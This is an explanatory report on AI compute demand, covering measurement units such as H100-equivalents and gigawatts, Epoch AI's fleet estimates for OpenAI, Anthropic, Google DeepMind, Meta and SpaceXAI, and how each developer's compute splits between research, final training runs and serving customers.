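# AI compute demand by use, and what it implies for the resources of frontier developers

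## What is AI compute, and how can its use be divided?

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, processors that perform a very large number of multiplications and additions in parallel. These operations make up most of the work a neural network requires. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell series, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. Epoch AI is a research institute that measures trends in AI, and much of the public evidence on compute consists of its estimates. Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and the fast links that let many chips work on one model.

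Forecasts of AI compute usually give a single total for the world or for an industry. That total is enough for planning power stations, but it is much less useful for predicting how fast the most capable models will improve. Their improvement depends on the compute that reaches a few companies, the frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A chip that ranks advertisements on Instagram, for example, adds to the world total but does not contribute to the next frontier model.

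Ownership of AI chips does not show who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, technology companies with very large data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, on some counts, Oracle. Most of them rent chips to other firms through their cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips, and compete for them with the parents' other activities.

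The relevant measure for a developer is therefore its fleet, meaning all the chips it can use at a given time, owned or rented. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the most detailed public account of how to estimate fleets, counts a chip once it is running in a data centre, even if it sometimes stands idle. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold.

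### Units, and why they disagree

The most common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. The H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits much of AI arithmetic. Analysts convert other chips to H100e by dividing their peak rate by that figure. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's seventh-generation TPU, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, instead starts from "total processing performance", the rate of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. The H100 scores about 15,800 on that scale (1,979 times 8). The two definitions agree for the H100 but can give different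 values for a chip that performs best in another number format.

Companies that build data centres tend to state their capacity in gigawatts because they have to secure the electricity. A gigawatt figure may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment (the "IT power") or the whole site including cooling, which draws roughly twice as much as the chips. OpenAI put its end-of-2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this means IT power, partly because a whole-site figure would imply surprisingly few chips.

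The number of H100e that a gigawatt can power depends on the age of the hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a gigawatt powers about 690,000 of them. A GB200, from the later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a gigawatt powers 1.2 million H100e. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts power a mix of generations equal to about 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

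Because chips are improving, compute also grows at different rates depending on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. That gap is about what one would expect from gains in energy efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, and 3 × 1.34 is about 4.0.

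Dollar figures can refer to capital expenditure (capex), which is an owner's spending on chips, buildings and power equipment that last for years, or to the rent a cloud customer pays. Capex figures vary in what they cover. The chip prices in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for instance, leave out servers, clusters and buildings. To estimate the number of chips from rent, an analyst divides the yearly bill by the hourly price per chip and by the 8,760 hours in a year. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. Both inputs are uncertain, because the spending rate is interpolated between annual totals and the price depends on who is paying. Epoch AI assumes $1.20 to $1.50 an hour for the chips Meta rented in 2025, and thinks Google may pay less than $1 an hour to run its own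 TPUs.

This makes it hard to say how large Anthropic was relative to OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic was 42% of OpenAI's size by reported cloud spending over the year, about 75% by gigawatts at the end of the year, and 68% by Epoch AI's central estimates in H100e. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its Trainium and TPU chips are probably cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Both would lower the spending ratio. The two companies' accounts may also cover different things. The gigawatt comparison may be unreliable because Anthropic's figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. The 68% is not an independent check, because Epoch AI based its Anthropic estimate on the same memo.

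Tokens are the units of text that a model reads or writes, each about three quarters of an English word by the rule of thumb in *Why we need more compute for inference*. Token counts are a fair measure of how much people use models but a bad measure of compute, because they add input to output and small models to large ones. A model first reads the whole input in parallel, then writes the output one token at a time. The chip's arithmetic speed limits reading, while its memory speed usually limits writing. Google says it serves 1.2 billion tokens a second, a figure that very likely includes input. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) converts this into roughly 130 million output tokens a second by assuming that models read eight tokens for each one they write.

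Input length matters even more. In the same analysis, Epoch AI modelled all the world's Blackwell chips running one large open model, Kimi K2.6. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. Longer requests like these are typical of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools.

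H100e does not track token capacity well either, because it measures arithmetic but not memory. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for agent-style inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Forecasts of token supply based on H100e supply will therefore be too low, at least while memory keeps improving this quickly.

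### Training, inference and serving

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next token well. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, with its parameters fixed.

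Development uses inference as well as training, so the two kinds of compute do not correspond to separate budgets for development and customers. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training run, which produces the version a company releases, is only the last step of development. It follows experiments at various scales, work on models that never reach the public, and the generation of synthetic data (training text that a model writes), which is inference. Research compute includes all of these steps and the final run.

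Much research compute is inference. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, and generating synthetic data is entirely inference. Inference is therefore a kind of computation, whatever its purpose. Serving compute is only the inference a developer runs for customers, paying or free.

"Training" and "inference" often have loose meanings in company figures. In a breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI treats the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on "training its models" in 2025 as its research compute, and derives $2.7 billion of "inference" from reported revenue and gross margin. Here "training" has to mean research and "inference" serving, since the labels would otherwise imply that Anthropic did no inference in its research. That reading is sensible because the two sums add up to the $6.8 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud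 compute that year.

Even a correct breakdown of compute spending by use can differ from a breakdown of the computation performed. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave chips waiting between runs or tied up in failed jobs and debugging, whereas developers take care to keep the hardware busy during a final training run. A dollar spent on experiments therefore probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

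### Why the usual segments overlap

Discussions of AI demand commonly divide it into training, inference, agents, enterprise and consumer, but these categories overlap because they classify different things. Training and inference are kinds of computation, enterprise and consumer are kinds of customer, and agents are a way of using a model. A consumer's personal assistant may be an agent, as may the coding tool a bank buys for its programmers, and the AI developer's own engineers use agents too.

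The overlap goes away if every hour of chip time gets two labels, one for its purpose and one for its customer.

| Purpose | Consumer | Company | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | none | none | Experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, unreleased models, final training runs |
| Serving | Free and paid chat, personal agents | Business subscriptions, models built into other firms' software, coding agents | none |
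| Developers' own agents | none | none | Agents that write code or do other work for the developer's staff |

Most of the cells are empty because the split between consumers and companies applies only to serving. Much of the work a developer's agents do is helping with research, so the bottom row needs a rule for what to count. The inference that runs an agent belongs in that row, and any training experiment the agent starts belongs under research. Company accounts may well put both under research and development, which makes the bottom row the hardest to fill with real numbers.

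Suppose a developer has a fleet of 100 units, all busy. Research takes 50 of them, including 15 for inference (reinforcement-learning attempts and synthetic data). Serving takes 45, of which 20 go to consumers and 25 to companies. The developer's own agents take the remaining 5. Agents also account for 4 of the consumer units and 15 of the company units. Adding up the usual segments gives a different total:

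| Segment | What falls under it | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All research | 50 |
| Inference | 15 in research, 45 in serving, 5 for own agents | 65 |
| Agents | 4 for consumers, 15 for companies, 5 for own use | 24 |
| Enterprise | All serving of companies | 25 |
| Consumer | All serving of consumers | 20 |
| Sum | | 184 |

The list counts 100 units of compute as 184. It also distorts growth. If companies double their use of agents from 15 units to 30, the developer needs 15 more units, but the sum of the segments rises by 45 because the list counts those 15 units under inference, agents and enterprise.

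Real figures can double-count compute in the same way. Alphabet's finance chief said that Google Cloud took about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025, and Epoch AI's central estimate for Google DeepMind is 46%. But Google Cloud also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and Epoch AI assigns about 35% of the Cloud half to DeepMind for this reason. Adding the two shares therefore counts about 17% of Google's compute twice. It leaves only 4% for ranking advertisements, maps, translation and the rest of Google, when the true remainder is closer to 21%. Epoch AI says these shares involve a lot of guesswork, but the overlap exists whatever its exact size.

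Other cases depend on which chips count as part of a developer's fleet. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not pay for and probably could not move to research. Epoch AI excludes these chips from OpenAI's fleet. It counts the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models as part of Anthropic's fleet, because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue. Whether such chips are counted may change the estimates by 10 to 25%.

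### World compute, a fleet and research compute

World compute is every AI chip in operation, whoever uses it. Epoch AI puts it at around 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold, assuming chips take a quarter to install. A single developer's fleet is far smaller (OpenAI's was about 1.7 million H100e), and only part of it is used for research. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic put a larger share towards research in the first half of 2026. Most of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

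These quantities can move separately. In 2025 world compute roughly tripled while OpenAI's fleet quadrupled. A fleet can grow faster than world compute only while there is headroom, meaning world compute that frontier developers do not yet use but could take over. Research compute can even fall while demand grows rapidly. If the imaginary developer could not add chips and its corporate customers wanted 15 more units for their agents, those units would have to come from the existing 100. Taking them all from research would cut it from 50 to 35, with no change in the developer's fleet or in the world total.

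## How much computing power does each frontier developer have?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had the most computing power of the five frontier developers, about 1.74 million H100e, and SpaceXAI the least, about 0.62 million. Both figures come from Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates, which cover all five developers on the same scale.

Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws from the ranges many times and calculates a fleet from each draw. The central estimate is the median of the results, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI says some of the input ranges involve guesswork, so the intervals do too.

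| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and DeepMind may well have had more computing power. But Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had more than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by then.

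### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence because the company published its own capacity. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its finance chief (Friar, 2026), gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts in four steps.

1. Find the power OpenAI added each year. Epoch AI assumes that chips stay in the fleet once installed, since OpenAI mostly rents on contracts lasting several years. OpenAI therefore added 0.4 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.3 in 2025.
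2. Divide each year's addition among Nvidia's chips in proportion to Nvidia's sales, allowing about a quarter for installation. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60% of the power, so 60 of every 100 megawatts that OpenAI added would have gone to H100s.
3. Work out how much power each chip really needs. A server uses 1,275 watts per H100 and 1,833 watts per GB200. Epoch AI multiplies these by about 1.14 to cover networking and other computing equipment, which gives roughly 1,450 and 2,090 watts.
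4. Divide the power by the watts per chip, then convert the chips to H100e.

The result is 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Dividing the growth by the added power gives about 700,000 H100e per gigawatt for 2024 and just over a million for 2025. The 2024 figure is close to the 690,000 that a gigawatt of H100s provides. The 2025 figure is between that and the 1.2 million that a gigawatt of GB200s provides, because OpenAI was adding both generations.

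The estimate of OpenAI's computing power depends heavily on the mix of chips. Its 1.9 gigawatts would have supported about 1.3 million H100e if they had all powered H100s, or about 2.3 million if they had all powered GB200s. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips only around the end of 2024, so the number OpenAI could have been using a year later depends on how long installation takes.

The other large uncertainty is whether OpenAI's figures cover power for whole sites. If so, its computing equipment drew less, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Rounding hardly affects the 2025 figure, but it matters for the early ones. A reported 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so OpenAI's power may have increased by a factor of anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024.

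The conversion also depends on OpenAI using almost only Nvidia chips, which was probably true in 2025 but will be less so in later years. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips. That is about a quarter of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI checks its power estimates against OpenAI's reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year and divides by the rental price of a chip. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the power estimate, though the interval is wider (1.14 to 2.41 million). The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe a particular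 date, whereas using a yearly bill requires estimating the rate of spending on that date.

The close match for 2025 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI interpreted OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because that reading agreed with the spending estimate. If OpenAI meant the power of whole sites, the power method would give up to 30% less, and the two results would be further apart.

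Nvidia told shareholders that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e in total by the end of 2025, of which OpenAI's fleet would be about an eighth.

### Anthropic: a rival's figure

Anthropic published no such series, so Epoch AI starts from the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic in an April 2026 memo to investors. Quartz (2026) notes that Bloomberg and CNBC also reported the memo, so there is little doubt about what OpenAI wrote, but it is much less clear how OpenAI got the figure. OpenAI also had a reason to pick a low number, because it was trying to persuade investors that Anthropic was falling behind. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

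Converting power into H100e is harder for Anthropic than for OpenAI because Anthropic uses three families of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 52% of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2, which provides 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, which provide about 977. The average is 865 per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers this estimate by only 15%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power estimate.

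Anthropic's cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet. If both companies had paid the same price per H100e and grown at the same pace during the year, Anthropic would have had about 0.73 million H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval.

Data centres provide a third kind of evidence, and I think it favours the larger figure.

 

Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, probably serves Anthropic as well. If Anthropic's total were 0.73 million H100e, these two sites would leave only about 60,000 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that it rents in significant numbers.

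### Developers inside larger companies

The computing power of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is hard to estimate because it depends on how their parent companies divide their chips. Epoch AI has fairly good estimates of what Google owns, which is 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. About 3.4 million H100e of that total were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of the running chips is 46%, or 1.58 million H100e. This combines 35% of the half that serves Google Cloud with 57% of the other half.

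Neither the 35% nor the 57% comes from Google. Epoch AI caps the Cloud share by comparing Google with its competitors. Google probably trails Anthropic and OpenAI in sales to businesses, so Gemini's business customers are unlikely to have needed more than a million H100e. The evidence on Google's internal half is weaker. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly shared AI research. OpenAI's research and development cost $19 billion that year, so DeepMind's research was probably on a similar scale. But Alphabet's figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google pays less for its own TPUs than OpenAI pays to rent chips. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind's share of the running chips could be from a third to two-thirds, or roughly 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e.

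Meta's chips also run recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.7 million H100e running and assigns 52% of that capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 81%. Rented capacity adds perhaps another 90,000. The 52% is based on little more than analysts' opinions. Some analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders took 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs, while the research firm SemiAnalysis attributed to the lab about half of the chips Meta added that year.

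Meta said that most of its 2025 capex would go to its "core business", but that category includes spending unrelated to AI, so the statement is limited evidence of how Meta divides its AI spending. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of capex goes to AI and 51% to the core business. The core business would then include the 30% of capex unrelated to AI, leaving 21% of capex for recommenders, which is less than a third of the AI spending.

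SpaceXAI also belongs to a larger company, but its parent rented none of the main sites to anyone else until May 2026, so there was no need to estimate SpaceXAI's share of them. Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2, both near Memphis, had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Other sites and rented chips added about 61,000, for a total of about 615,000. The documentation gives a higher median of 635,000 because it allows for a one-in-three chance that more of Colossus 2 was already running.

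### Models hosted by cloud companies

Epoch AI counts the chips on which cloud companies host Anthropic's models, but not those on which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's. It is debatable whether such chips should count toward a developer's computing power. The developer earns money from them, as it does from its own serving compute, but usually keeps a smaller share of the revenue (historically 20% for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud).

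Epoch AI's choice follows each company's accounts. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the treatment depends on which party controls the customer relationship. Anthropic considers itself that party, so it books all the revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. This rule is reasonable for revenue, but a company can control the customer relationship without controlling the chips.

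Counting hosted models for Anthropic but not for OpenAI makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that hosted models took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and that Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models may have used up to 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Excluding hosted models for both companies lowers Anthropic's fleet from 68% of OpenAI's to about 61%. Including them for both lowers it to about 55% if Microsoft's hosting was at the 25% upper estimate.

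For research, control of the chips matters more than revenue, which is a reason to leave the chips that other companies use to host a developer's models out of both fleets. The case for adding Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's has also weakened since 2025, because under terms renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of Microsoft's revenue from hosting its models.

### The five developers' share of world compute

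The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if chips take a quarter to install. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running.

Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51%, but the 12 million assumes slower installation, which would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. Using the low end of Epoch AI's range for the share of Google's and Meta's chips in operation, the five developers' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The shorter delay is more plausible for late 2025. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months that spring, and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year.

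The share was therefore probably below half. If every developer were at the top of its interval, the total would be 8.8 million H100e, or 55% of 16 million, but that would mean Epoch AI had underestimated all five. Chips that cloud companies use to host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could raise the share by up to 5 percentage points.

Much of the remaining compute is at Google and Meta, which had up to 2.7 million H100e running outside their frontier laboratories, including TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic. Epoch AI suggests that smaller developers of language models and companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download, account for a good part of the rest. Models for images, biology and robotics also use AI chips.

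The five developers' share of world compute rose during 2025. Their combined fleets grew about 4.2 times, from 1.5 to 6.1 million H100e, while world compute roughly tripled. The 2024 figures for Google and Meta are rough, and Epoch AI calls its assumption about Google for that year a "fairly unprincipled guess". The trend is clearer for OpenAI alone.

### Changes during 2026

According to its *Leading AI companies* page, Epoch AI last updated its fleet estimates in September 2026, so December 2025 is still the latest date with a figure for every developer. Several fleets have grown substantially since December. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Project Rainier's Indiana campus gained about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. These additions alone equal about 40% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.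 SpaceX's own laboratory still had around 1.1 million H100e by mid-2026 because Colossus 2 had expanded.

Anthropic's spending has risen even faster. It spent $6.8 billion on compute in all of 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI estimates third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, including infrastructure.

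These sums are hard to convert into numbers of chips because prices have changed so much. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If the GPUs are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times what Epoch AI assumes Meta paid in 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter spending would rent about 1 million H100e at that price, or about 3 million at $1.50 an hour.

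## How much of it goes to research and training, and how much to customers?

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving customers. Only about a tenth of the research spending went to final training runs. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving. Anthropic spent more on research than on serving customers in 2025 and probably did so again in the first half of 2026, although its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year.

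### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was "amortized", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule, which means OpenAI actually spent $2 billion. It adds the $3 billion for training because nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI distinguishes training from research. Research and training together then come to $5 billion, or 74% of a total of $6.8 billion.

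The assumed schedule has little effect on the split. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, research would come to $6 billion and its share would rise only to 77%. A bigger weakness is that the documents' figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. Epoch AI still thinks the totals are about right. OpenAI had revenue of around $3.7 billion that year and lost heavily, which fits a compute bill of this size, and spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a plausible margin of about 50%.

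If OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 were split evenly, research and serving would each come to about $8 billion. Research spending would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 in a year, and serving by about 4.5. Some of the difference in growth may come from definitions, because the 2024 and 2025 splits are based on different evidence.

### How accounting moves compute between research and serving

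Leaked documents point to a much higher inference bill. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, by the newsletter writer Ed Zitron, gives quarterly figures for OpenAI's inference spending on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They total $3.77 billion for 2024, twice the figure in the investor documents, and $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025, more than half of the cloud bill for that whole year. If fourth-quarter spending only matched the third quarter's, inference took about $12.3 billion, or three quarters of the year's bill.

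Both sets of figures could be accurate if they count different things. Suppose the imaginary developer uses 50 units for research (15 of them for inference), 45 for serving (12 of them for people who pay nothing) and 5 for its own agents. The split between research and customers then depends on how those units are labeled.

| Way of counting | "Research" or "training" | "Serving" or "inference" |
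|---|---|---|
| By purpose, with the developer's own agents left out | 50 | 45 |
| By purpose, with its own agents under research | 55 | 45 |
| By kind of computation | 35 | 65 |
| Paying customers against everything else | 67 | 33 |

The fleet is the same in every row, yet the research figure ranges from 35 to 67.

If OpenAI's Azure bills divide chip time by kind of computation, as in the third row, the inference total includes time spent generating reinforcement-learning attempts and synthetic data. That could be a lot of time, because OpenAI's reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

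Free users may also explain some of the gap. The Information reported that OpenAI's "cost of revenue" was $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, while Zitron's documents show $5.02 billion of inference costs in the same six months. A company can count the cost of serving free users as marketing, on the grounds that some of them will later subscribe. An estimate of serving compute based on cost of revenue would then leave out the compute used by free users, who are most of the people using ChatGPT.

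Revenue shares can bias the estimate in the other direction, because they buy no computation but a company may well include them in its cost of revenue. An analyst who treats that whole cost as compute will overstate spending on serving customers. Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and according to Zitron it received $866 million in the first nine months of 2025. At 20%, those payments imply revenue of at least $4.3 billion over the nine months, but The Information had reported $4.3 billion for the first six alone. Either the documents leave something out or Microsoft's share applied to only part of the revenue.

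OpenAI's accounts leave out Microsoft's own hosting of OpenAI's models. Including the upper estimate for this hosting would lower the research share from about 50% to 40% without changing the amount of research.

An even split between research and customers is still the best single estimate for 2025. Serving customers may have taken somewhat more than half of the compute, but three quarters is hard to believe. That share would leave about $4 billion for research compute, less than in 2024, in a year when OpenAI's research and development cost $19 billion.

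### Final training runs

Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI spent on final training runs for the models it released between about spring 2024 and spring 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI assumes it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of each range, such as 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.10, give a cost of just under $400 million. The other models bring the total to roughly $480 million, or 9.6% of research compute.

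The share of final runs depends on what OpenAI chose to release. If it had not released GPT-4.5, it would have used the same amount of compute, but the run would have counted as an unreleased model and the share would have dropped to about 2%. A full-scale run that fails halfway also counts as other research. So a low share does not mean that developers use nearly all the rest for small experiments.

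OpenAI in 2024 could have been an exception. Denain and Wu could check because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their research compute spending. They count $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025 and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025. They compare these sums with the cost of the models each company released in a window one quarter later, since developers pay for a model some months before it comes out.

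They estimate the cost of most final runs from the number of operations the run needed:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chip-hours a run takes are its total operations divided by the chip's peak speed in operations a second, its utilisation (the fraction of that peak achieved in practice) and 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision usual for training. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations on it takes about 11 million chip-hours, which costs about $22 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu do not know the true utilisation or price, so they draw both at random 50,000 times from plausible ranges. Utilisation is lower for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

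Final training runs used 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's higher share is due in large part to one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but this underestimates the share because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

MiniMax's 22.6% may be too high for another reason. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, which conflicts with the $141 million given for those nine months plus the quarter before them. If the nine-month figure is correct, spending over the four quarters was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower. Z.ai's 12.3% is probably too high as well, because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside providers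 but leaves out its own hardware.

We can be confident that final runs took a minority of research compute at all three companies, but the differences between the companies are much less certain. A report that a model "cost $50 million to train" usually covers only the final run. The full research bill at these three developers was between four and ten times as large.

### What this implies for the cost of following

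Denain and Wu use the comparison to test the idea that followers use a larger share of their research compute for final runs than leaders do. A leading developer does not know which research directions will work, so it has to try many of them at scale. A follower can read the leader's publications, hear rumours, study the leader's models or train on their output (distillation), so it should need fewer experiments.

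MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has also said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide error ranges for each.

The share of compute that goes to final training runs is also a poor measure of how much a follower saves. A follower that runs a tenth of the leader's experiments and trains its final model with a tenth of the compute has the same share as the leader but spends a tenth as much. Actual spending differed by more than that. MiniMax's research compute bill was about 3% of OpenAI's 2024 bill, and Z.ai's was about 4%. But their models were less capable than OpenAI's, and they bought compute later, when developers knew more about how to use it, so matching the leader could cost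 a good deal more than 3 or 4% of the leader's bill.

OpenAI's figures suggest a limit on how much a follower could save by skipping experiments. Even a follower that needed no exploration would have to pay for the final training runs if it trained models of the same size with the same methods, so it would save at most about 90% of OpenAI's research bill. Larger savings would require cheaper training or smaller models.

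### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so research accounts for 60%. The research figure comes from a press report. Epoch AI calculated the serving figure from a 40% gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) reported by The Information, assuming the other 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue went to inference for customers.

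The calculation assumes that Anthropic's cost of revenue was all compute and covered all the inference it did for users. The true serving figure would be lower if that cost included payment fees or customer support, and higher if free users were accounted for elsewhere. Both errors are probably small, because the two sums match the reported cloud bill. The revenue figure also came from an "optimistic" projection, though it was made in December, near the end of the year.

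Anthropic provided better evidence on the totals on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a preliminary prospectus, which the company may still change. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. If the press total for 2025 is right, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half of that year, and its spending doubled in the following six months.

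The $8.945 billion is a disclosed expense. The split that Downing reports, with most of the sum going to research and less than a third to customers, is less certain because the customers' share is an estimate. The split also leaves room for a third category, such as compute that Anthropic's staff used for other work. Research came to at least about $6 billion if it took everything that didn't go to customers, but "most" only requires more than half.

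Even the weaker reading implies a large increase. Half of the bill is about $4.5 billion, more than Anthropic reportedly spent on research compute in all of 2025. It is also about as much as the company spent on all compute in the preceding six months.

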